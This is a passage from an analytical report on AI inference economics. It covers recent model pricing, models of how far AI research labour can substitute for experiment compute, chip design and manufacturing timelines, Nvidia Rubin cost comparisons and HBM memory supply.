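OpenAI claims savings of this kind for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of professional work, and wrote 22% fewer output tokens. Independent data in a blog post by micjm, *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), are consistent with this. The post compares the number of reasoning tokens each model uses with the number its opponents use on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were close to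 normal, while both GPT-6.2 models used far fewer than their opponents.

The shorter output may have reduced quality somewhat. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra gained five points on the general index but none on the index for coding agents, where Sol lost three. Sol's loss came mainly from a 14-point drop on a question-answering test, where it left out key facts more often than GPT-6.1 Sol had. Training a model to write less could cause such omissions, though Artificial Analysis doesn't say that it did.

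OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the change took. GPT-6.2 Sol came out seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, but that gap doesn't measure the training time, because a developer can start work on one version before releasing the previous one.

### What a cheaper release can show

GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September 2026, looks like a case of large savings from retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, at a fifth of the price. Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Sol cost $2 and $10. Independent tests in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) support the claim. Sol scored one point lower than Astra on the general index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26. Astra's lead was wider on some tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets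 surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Astra still led on a benchmark of scientific work, where it cost $23.80 per task and Sol cost $5.47.

Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the low price. Each of GPT-6.1 Sol's token prices was a fifth of Astra's or less, yet its cost per task was 22% of Astra's, so it must have used more tokens than Astra. It also wrote 10% to 30% more output than GPT-6 Sol, the version it replaced after a week, but cost 31% less per task. The only price that had changed was that of cached input, which fell from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens. If the two versions read the same amount of input, cached text must have made up nearly two-thirds of GPT-6 Sol's bill. Otherwise, GPT-6.1 Sol must have read less.

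The $0.72 is what a customer pays. OpenAI doesn't publish its margins, so its own cost is unknown. If its margins on the two models differ as much as Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic's margin changed over a few months, it might earn 70% on Astra and 38% on Sol. Astra would then cost OpenAI $0.98 per task and Sol $0.45, only a 2.2-fold gap. If the margins were reversed, the gap would be more than ninefold.

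Companies also change prices for commercial reasons. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, describes developers competing on cost and warns that a price war could hurt their margins. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until the end of the month and at twice that afterwards, with no change to the model. In an older example, Du notes that DeepSeek R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and concludes that the premium for reasoning models came from market power. DeepSeek could have priced R1 below cost, but Patel and colleagues estimate that its input cost at most $0.226 per million tokens, which makes Du's reading plausible for that model.

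If OpenAI doesn't sell Sol at a loss, Sol's price implies that by late September OpenAI could deliver near-Astra performance for at most $0.72 per task. The price doesn't show which change made that possible. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching when it priced GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are serving savings that happened to arrive with a new model. The few weeks between Astra and Sol are also weak evidence of fast progress, because Martindale's comparison of mid-tier models and flagships dates from 4 September, so a gap of this size already existed in the market.

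Artificial Analysis rates GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. This result uses a newer version of the index, so its dollar figures can't be compared with the September ones. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task on that version, down from $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had cut Astra's input and output prices by 20% and its cached-input price by 60%. If cached input made up 40% of the old bill, the price cuts alone would account for the whole fall.

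OpenAI reports a larger fall in cost, to less than a third of the old level, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. Price cuts of at most 60% can't produce that alone, so either the new model used fewer tokens or more of its input came from the cache. This is better evidence that a change in the model's behaviour saved computing than a price list would be, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

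### How far researchers can replace experiments

Retrained models come out of experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI systems supplied far more research labour and the number of chips stayed the same, progress might speed up a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

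*Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight of compute is α, and ρ is the substitution parameter. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how strongly a lab shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K still at 1, the speed of progress approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the ceiling is about 5.7 (0.5^(−2.5)) for ρ = −0.4 and 32 (0.5^(−5)) for ρ = −0.2. At the lower ceiling, progress that took a year at the old rate would still take about nine weeks. When ρ is zero, there is no ceiling, and with equal weights the speed of progress grows with the square root of labour.

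| Research labour | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100 times | 3.9× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000 times | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000 times | 5.5× | 20× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | no ceiling |

Cheaper inference directly increases L. If AI systems do all the research, the twentyfold cut in running cost from the first section's example multiplies L by twenty. By the formula, progress would then be 2.9 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 4.5 times as fast at ρ = 0.

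### The dispute over the ceiling

Epoch AI has argued that the ceiling could be low. It cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. In response, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

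He argues, in part, that the economic estimates don't fit this case. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. Economists find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers might do so within weeks.

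Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips. He points out that the number of experiments the world could run at close to the size of the largest models has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet progress didn't slow down. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because the largest models grow too.

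Finally, he finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimize every program the lab uses, and he doubts the speed-up would be less than tenfold. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. If that is right, better researchers alone would exceed a ceiling of 5.7.

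The argument from past progress is weaker than it looks, because total compute grew during the same decade and could have made up for the falling number of large experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. The tenfold minimum rests on judgement and conversations with researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower ceiling. He also says the choice between −0.2 and 0, both within his range, matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold difference at 1,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase the effective compute for training at least 100,000-fold within a year.

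### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the labs' response should show how easily one replaces the other.

The basic model estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, because the labs bought so much more compute. At that value, the two replace each other easily and there is no ceiling. The other model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which equals its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because frontier models grew. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which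 is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year, even though that number is the key input to the second model. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation accounts for 98% of the variation. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job postings and similar sources.

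Other work mostly assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, or leaves the question out. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses an elasticity of one in its main model and notes that the best investment plan would include more scientists if compute replaced them less easily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits experiment compute but notes that it could be a strong complement to research labour. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore apply only if chips for experiments aren't scarce.

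Cunningham and colleagues model the whole feedback loop and calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply an increase of about 9%, though that figure has been rising. The researchers ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, which would also help estimate α.

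### Whether inference research has a higher ceiling

The ceilings of 5.7 and 32 are based on equal weights for compute and labour. If a lab divides its budget well, compute's weight equals its share of research spending, which differs greatly between kinds of inference research. If an engineer costs $150 an hour and a chip $3, the ceiling depends on how many chips each engineer keeps running.

| Chips per engineer | Compute's share of spending | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
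|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | about 19,000× | over 300 million× |
| 8 | 14% | 140× | 20,000× |
| 72 | 59% | 3.7× | 14× |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.1× | 1.3× |

No one has tested the formula anywhere near the largest numbers. They show only that something other than experiment compute, such as the hardware floor, would stop progress first. Research on single kernels belongs in the first row because an agent can time a kernel on one chip in seconds. Most tuning of settings, like the search by Yildirim and colleagues, belongs there too.

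The sceptic's point about near-frontier experiments is also weaker here. An engineer testing a new kernel or scheduler needs the model that customers use now, which doesn't grow during the work. A faster kernel reduces the chip time that later experiments need. The quality test in the previous section took 18 hours of chip time per version and would take nine on software twice as fast.

Extra labour can speed up research on how a whole rack divides its requests much less than other software research, because one experiment can occupy 72 chips. Nvidia's improvements to DeepSeek R1 in MLPerf included changes of this kind, so some of the largest recent software gains came from the research that more labour would speed up least. Engineers can replace some of these experiments with simulations or tests on a few chips, but delays between chips and uneven loads may show up only on the full rack.

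Savings that need a new training run vary widely in how much compute they take. Distilling a model into an existing small one takes a few hundred chip-hours per attempt, so a lab can try many students at once. New architectures need more, though researchers can often test the idea on small models first. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among the innovations that used significant resources, however, the compute required doubled every year. The paper's list includes only innovations that succeeded, so it leaves out the compute used on failed ideas.

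Small experiments can help researchers choose a new mixture of experts or attention design, but they don't shorten the final training run. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size still takes six weeks to train on 1,000 B200s. A lab can shorten the run by using more chips, if it has them and the training program divides the work well, or by finding a training method that needs less arithmetic. Ten times as many researchers can help find such a method, but a run that uses it can't start until they do.

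## How long a better chip takes to design, make and install

A better accelerator typically takes two and a half to three years to go from first specification to paid service. Design takes most of that time, and the remaining work takes about a year. AI systems might greatly shorten the design work, but extra research labour would do much less to speed up the rest, which depends on factories, tests and buildings.

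### From specification to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip development into 13 stages. Architects first simulate many alternatives to decide how many multipliers and how much on-chip memory the chip should have, and how the parts connect. Logic designers then write code describing what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. In most modern chips, only 20% to 30% of this code is new. The rest comes from earlier designs or from companies that license ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers.

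Verification, which checks that the code behaves correctly in every situation, takes up to 70% of a project's total effort. Much of it is computing, and one full round of tests can use thousands of processor-hours. To run software on a chip that doesn't exist yet, engineers load the design into emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips. Emulators run at about 50 megahertz, a thousand times faster than ordinary simulation. One second of work on a two-gigahertz chip would take 40 seconds on an emulator and about 11 hours in simulation. People still have to decide what to test, and writing tests for the last rare cases can take weeks.

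In physical layout, software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and wires them together. Engineers check the result against the factory's rules, then send it to the factory, a step called tape-out. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual development time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, often longer. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* describes a team of only about 30 engineers who taped out a mid-sized accelerator in 18 months, the fast end of that range.

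### From tape-out to a working rack

The factory first makes masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, then builds up the layers on silicon wafers in thousands of steps. Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to the first chips at 8 to 12 weeks, and the time for wafers in general at three to four months. A customer can pay for priority and save several weeks on the first batch.

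Packaging joins several pieces of silicon, called dies, to each other and to their memory. Testers then check every chip and run some hot for 72 to 168 hours to find those likely to fail early. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and each corrected version, called a stepping, adds months. A full set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars.

Nvidia began shipping production racks of its Rubin generation about a year after it said it had taped out the chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, reported the tape-out in August 2025. The cloud company CoreWeave published results from a pre-production rack in July 2026, and production racks began shipping the next month.

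| Stage | Time | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | part of the 18 to 24 months before tape-out | thinking, with some computing |
| Logic design | part of the same period | thinking |
| Verification | part of the same period, up to 70% of total effort | thinking and computing |
| Physical layout | part of the same period | mostly computing |
| Masks and first wafers | 8 to 12 weeks | physical |
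| Packaging, testing, corrections, volume wafers and racks | about nine months for Rubin | mostly physical |

The nine months are Rubin's year minus about three months for the first wafers. Other companies need longer. Patel and colleagues expected AMD to have engineering samples of its first 72-chip rack, built around the MI455X, in the second half of 2026, but expected manufacturing delays to push the first production tokens to the second quarter of 2027.

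### How much AI tools have shortened the design

Companies that sell chip-design software claim large gains. Synopsys says its verification agent gets to checked logic code up to 50 times faster, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026). That figure is the company's best case and covers only part of the project. Faster computers also help with the simulations. Nvidia claims that two widely used verification programs run 1.5 times as fast on its new Vera processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

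Nvidia is still some way from designing chips automatically. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes a March 2026 conversation in which Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said he would like to tell an AI model to design a GPU and then go skiing for a couple of days. The current uses he described were narrower, such as a system that lays out a chip's building blocks.

Researchers disagree about how well AI can lay out chips. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their program, later called AlphaChip, could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the work and found that older methods often did better. Google replied that they had skipped the program's pre-training and given it too little computing power. Even if Google is right, the program speeds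 up only part of layout, which is one stage of chip design.

The boldest claim about a whole project comes from OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom, which say they took Jalapeño, an inference chip they designed together, from initial design to tape-out in nine months. That would be about half the usual time. They haven't shown how much of the saving came from AI. Broadcom already had networking and other designs to reuse, and "initial design" could mean a point after much of the architecture was settled. The chip still had to be made and installed in data centres, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* puts the start of large-scale deployment at the end of 2026.

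A company can release chips more often than its development time suggests by overlapping projects. EVMagz reports that Elon Musk is aiming for a nine-month design cycle at Tesla, where work on the AI6 chip began before the AI5 design was finished. With overlapping projects, Tesla could release a chip every nine months even if each one took two years to develop.

Some of the gain from better tools also keeps schedules from getting longer. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows about 50% a year and design productivity about 20%. At those rates, the engineering hours for a new chip grow about 25% a year, so tools that doubled productivity once would offset only about three years of growth.

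Amdahl's law limits the benefit of faster chip design, as it did for faster kernels. A chip might need 21 months of design and 12 months from tape-out to shipping. If producing checked logic code takes 14 of the 21 months and an agent does it 50 times faster, that work takes about nine days. The whole project then takes 19 months instead of 33, which is 1.7 times as fast. If AI did the entire design instantly, the project would still take a year. A perfect design finished in November 2026 would reach customers in November 2027 at Rubin's pace.

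Shibo Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, thinks development could fall to a third of today's length. He points out that some teams now take days to fix design problems that used to take weeks or even a quarter. Cutting the example above to a third would leave 11 months, less than the time after tape-out alone, so his forecast depends on faster testing and manufacturing as well as faster design. He expects hardware tests to become smaller and cheaper, but factories would still need months to process the wafers.

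### Shorter routes to new hardware

Some changes skip part of this schedule. The smallest is a minor stepping, in which engineers change only the wiring above the transistors, usually to repair faults. They can test the change first by cutting and joining wires on an existing chip with a focused ion beam. They then need only a few new masks and less checking. A minor stepping can't add memory bandwidth or many multipliers, so it seldom lowers the cost of a token much.

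A company can also build a new rack around an existing chip. Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra GPUs in servers of eight (the B300) and in racks of 72 (the GB300). The earlier comparison of Blackwell racks and servers found an almost threefold gain at moderate speeds and almost none at high speeds. SemiAnalysis's *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* adds July 2026 estimates at 200 tokens a second per user, a very high speed.

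| Model and workload | B300 server | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | $1.41 | $2.10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | $0.119 | $0.595 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, long agent sessions | $0.019 | $0.014 |

The rack cost more in the two short tests and about a quarter less in the agent sessions. Part of the fivefold gap in the second row probably comes from software, because the rack ran at eight-bit precision and the server at four-bit. New racks can also be slow to make. Nvidia had reliability problems with the copper connections in its first Blackwell racks, and AMD's first rack is late.

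### Chips with one model wired in

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. Its first chip, HC1, holds Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, says Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. He also says HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as current hardware and uses a tenth of the power.

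Two months is possible in principle because Taalas designs one general chip in advance and changes only its last layers for each model, much as a minor stepping does. The factory can therefore prepare most of the chip before the model exists. But Taalas hasn't demonstrated that speed with a new model. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the model in HC1 dates from July 2024, 19 months before the chip's release, and suspects a long lead time. The delay may instead reflect the time Taalas needed to design its first general chip. Bajic says the company chose the model because it was small and openly available.

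HC1's advantage in total output is also smaller than its advantage in speed per user. It produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, hundreds of times what an H100 gives each user at its cheapest setting. But in the earlier calculation the H100 serves 238 users at once, for a total of about 10,000 tokens a second at its hardware floor. If 17,000 is the most HC1 can produce, its total output is less than twice the H100's. Most of any cost advantage would then have to come from a cheaper chip, and the twentyfold figure is Bajic's own claim.

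Size is another obstacle. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that HC1 is almost as large as an H100 but holds only 8 billion parameters. At that density, DeepSeek R1 would need 84 chips. Taalas says 30, which implies a chip nearly three times as dense. HC1 also stores its weights in three and six bits, which Bajic admits makes its answers worse. He says the next generation will use four bits.

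The owner of a chip with a model wired into it can adjust the model with small add-on weights but can't replace it. If a model stays useful for one year and a GPU for five, a chip that costs a twentieth as much to build as the GPU costs a quarter as much per year of use. Such a chip could suit a stable, heavily used model but would be a poor match for one that its developer replaces every few weeks.

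According to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), AMD has bought the AI chip developer Taalas for up to $2.9 billion and plans to use its chips alongside ordinary GPUs, but it hasn't named a product or a date.

### What a new generation buys

Patel and colleagues compared Nvidia's Blackwell racks with the older Hopper chips on DeepSeek R1. Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens a second per user and 65 times as many at 116. The chips' basic specifications account for only about 1.5 times the capacity per dollar. A B200 has about 2.3 times the 16-bit arithmetic of an H100 and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, but a GB200 costs 59% more per hour. Most of the remaining gain comes from four-bit arithmetic and fast links among 72 chips. The ratio is larger at the higher speed because the older chip can run only tiny batches, as in the earlier comparison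 of the H100 and H200.

Rubin's advantage over Blackwell also depends on the speed each user gets and on the software the older chip runs. Nvidia promises inference at a tenth of Blackwell's cost per million tokens, and CoreWeave reports ten times the throughput per megawatt. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, found that the tenfold figure compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. Compared with a GB300 running July 2026 software, Rubin's advantage per megawatt was about twofold up to 100 tokens a second per user and about fourfold around 200. Part of the tenfold gain therefore came from software improvements that Blackwell's owners already had.

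The gain per dollar is smaller still, since Ibarra and colleagues put the cost of owning a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about a third as much between 200 and 250. The two-thirds figure implies that a Rubin GPU produces about 2.9 times as many tokens as a GB200, close to the 2.8-fold increase in memory bandwidth. All these results rest on CoreWeave's data from one engineering sample, and Ibarra and colleagues hadn't verified that data.

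Nvidia has since reported a larger gain for Rubin, of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, in a test of long agent sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis had yet to review the result. SemiAnalysis's cost estimates show that a GB300 rack can't reach 200 tokens a second on this workload. At 160 the rack is probably close to its limit, where its throughput is so low that the ratio becomes very large. Rubin may well be much better for fast agents, but a provider that serves them more slowly shouldn't expect a thirtyfold gain.

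Rubin can also store each weight as a three-bit pointer into a table of eight values, or 3.125 bits per weight including the table. In this format, the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of the six needed at 4.5 bits. Earlier Nvidia chips can't unpack such a format while they multiply. Rubin's owners will have to test how much accuracy a model loses, because 512 weights share each table and its eight values may represent some of them poorly.

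### Why the average cost falls more slowly

A provider doesn't replace all its chips when a new one arrives. Its average cost is

*average cost = s × cost on new chips + (1 − s) × cost on old chips*

where s is the share of tokens that the new chips produce. If new chips supply a quarter of the tokens at a third of the old cost, the average falls by only a sixth, from 1 to 0.83.

If the new chips instead account for a quarter of spending, they supply half of all tokens, because they produce three times as many tokens per dollar as the old ones. The average cost then falls by a third. The table shows how far the average cost falls as the new chips' share of spending changes.

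| New chips' share of spending | 1.5 times the tokens per dollar | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 17% | 47% |
| 25% | 11% | 33% | 69% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 82% |

Rubin still makes up a small share of the chips in use. It brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in that quarter and about $89 billion in the one before, so Rubin accounted for only a tenth of the two quarters' sales and a smaller share of all the chips in use. With 1.5 times the tokens per dollar, it would have lowered the average cost per token by less than 5%. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* lists Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies already running Rubin racks.

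Owners keep old chips because they have already paid for them. Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model, so an old chip can stay profitable to run long after a better one goes on sale. However, fast growth in spending speeds the shift to new chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year. If spending doubles every year, the past year's purchases make up half of all spending to date, so a new generation that took over all production would account for half of the total within a year.

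The cost of running one model can fall faster than the average across a provider's fleet. The provider can move its most expensive model to the new racks and leave smaller ones on the old chips. That model's cost then falls at once to the new chip's level, but only for as many copies as the new racks can run.

### Factories, packaging and power

A new design helps only if a factory has the capacity to make it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. A new manufacturing process takes about as long. In Wong and colleagues' timeline for Intel's 18A process, early customers had a preliminary design kit in September 2022, and Intel launched its first 18A processors in January 2026.

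The factory also needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print a chip's finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it ships a few dozen a year. ASML and its suppliers have to expand their own plants to ship more, so extra designers can't raise that number quickly.

Packaging capacity also limits chip production. A lithography machine can print a die of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so larger accelerators combine several dies. AMD's MI455X uses 12 for logic alone. Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer capacity, and TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Complicated packages also carry risks. Intel's Ponte Vecchio, a GPU with 47 active dies, arrived years late and fell far short of its original performance targets.

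Chip companies therefore reserve capacity well ahead. Shilov puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion. Nvidia's recent gross margin implies that it spends about $29 billion a quarter making its products, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at the present rate. Nvidia evidently expects to grow, and a competitor with a better design might have to wait for the remaining capacity.

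Finished racks also need a building with power. A large new grid connection can take years if the utility has to add lines and substations. Some developers avoid that wait by generating electricity on site, though the turbines or other equipment they need have waiting times too. Headlines in SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) forecast 50 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2027 and raise the possibility that American sites will generate more than 40 gigawatts of their own power by 2028.

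Where power limits output, tokens per megawatt matter more than tokens per dollar. An owner who replaces GB300 racks with Rubin racks in the same building could roughly double token output at moderate speeds without a new grid connection. Replacement takes much less time than building a new site, but the owner gives up racks that still work, and the building's cooling and wiring must suit the new ones.

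## Memory bandwidth and the supply of fast memory

An installed accelerator's memory bandwidth is fixed, and decode often reaches that limit before any other. A provider that wants more bandwidth per chip has to buy new accelerators with newer memory. Three companies make nearly all of that memory, and by the end of 2026 they had promised most of their output for years ahead.

### How HBM is built

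A standard DDR5 memory module sends data to the processor over 64 wires and reaches 51 gigabytes a second. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, has 2,048 data connections, called pins, so at the same speed per pin it delivers 32 times as much data. To fit so many connections, manufacturers stack as many as 16 thin memory dies on a base die that manages the traffic, and run vertical metal wires through the stack. The accelerator's maker places several stacks beside the processor in one package, connected to it by thousands of short wires.

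The accelerator's bandwidth follows from three numbers:

*bandwidth in bytes per second = stacks × pins per stack × bits per second per pin ÷ 8*

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4 memory, and each pin carries 9.375 gigabits a second, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*. The GPU's total memory bandwidth is therefore 19,200 gigabytes a second.

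Changing any of the three numbers takes new hardware. An industry standard sets the number of pins, which stayed at 1,024 from the first HBM in 2013 until HBM4 doubled it in 2026. The speed per pin depends on circuits in both the memory and the processor. The number of stacks depends on the processor's size, because the stacks connect along its edges. In Ma and Patterson's list of HBM generations, bandwidth per stack rose from 128 to 2,048 gigabytes a second in those 13 years, about 24% a year.

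Nvidia wanted Rubin's memory to run faster than the standard's 8 gigabits per second per pin, and during 2025 it raised its target from 9 to about 11, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. In September 2026 it quietly lowered Rubin's listed bandwidth from 22,000 to 19,200 gigabytes a second, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). Rubin therefore has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B200; the 2.8 times in the previous section uses the older figure. CoreWeave's test results date from July, so production racks may perform slightly worse if its sample ran at the higher speed.

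### Bandwidth compared with arithmetic

The table gives Nvidia's published peak figures for successive accelerators. Rubin's 8-bit speed in the rack is half its listed 4-bit speed of 35,000 trillion operations a second, which is about the ratio Nvidia lists for the eight-GPU server.

| Accelerator | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit operations (trillion/s) | 8-bit operations (trillion/s) | Bytes per 1,000 16-bit operations | Bytes per 1,000 8-bit operations |
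|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 32 | 900 | 125 | – | 7.2 | – |
| A100 | 80 | 2,039 | 312 | – | 6.5 | – |
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 989 | 1,979 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| H200 | 141 | 4,800 | 989 | 1,979 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| B200 | 192 | 8,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Rubin, 72-GPU rack | 288 | 19,200 | – | 17,500 | – | 1.1 |
| Rubin, eight-GPU server | 250 | 16,250 | – | 16,250 | – | 1.0 |

Memory bandwidth is still growing more slowly than compute. Rubin can read nearly 40% fewer bytes per 8-bit operation than the B200. The H200 temporarily reversed the trend because Nvidia put faster memory on almost the same processor as before.

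The shift changes which resource limits a model like DeepSeek R1, whose latent attention uses a B200's memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity about equally. In 8 bits, that attention does 512 operations per byte of cache. A Rubin GPU can do about 910 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so nearly half of its arithmetic capacity would be idle while it reads long caches. On such work Rubin would be about 2.4 times as fast as a B200, although it has 3.9 times the arithmetic capacity.

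AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and a bandwidth of 23,300 gigabytes a second, according to Hardwareluxx. If its stacks hold 36 gigabytes each, like Rubin's, it has 12 of them, and each pin needs to run at only 7.6 gigabits a second to reach that bandwidth. AMD began shipping the chip in volume in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who makes HBM and how much is sold

South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all advanced memory. The bank Nomura estimates that SK hynix has almost half of the HBM market, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), though analysts at Bernstein think Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

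SK hynix told investors in October that its HBM and ordinary memory were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That includes deals still under discussion, and signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers ask for more than twice what it can supply. Samsung has allocated all its HBM4 for 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory.

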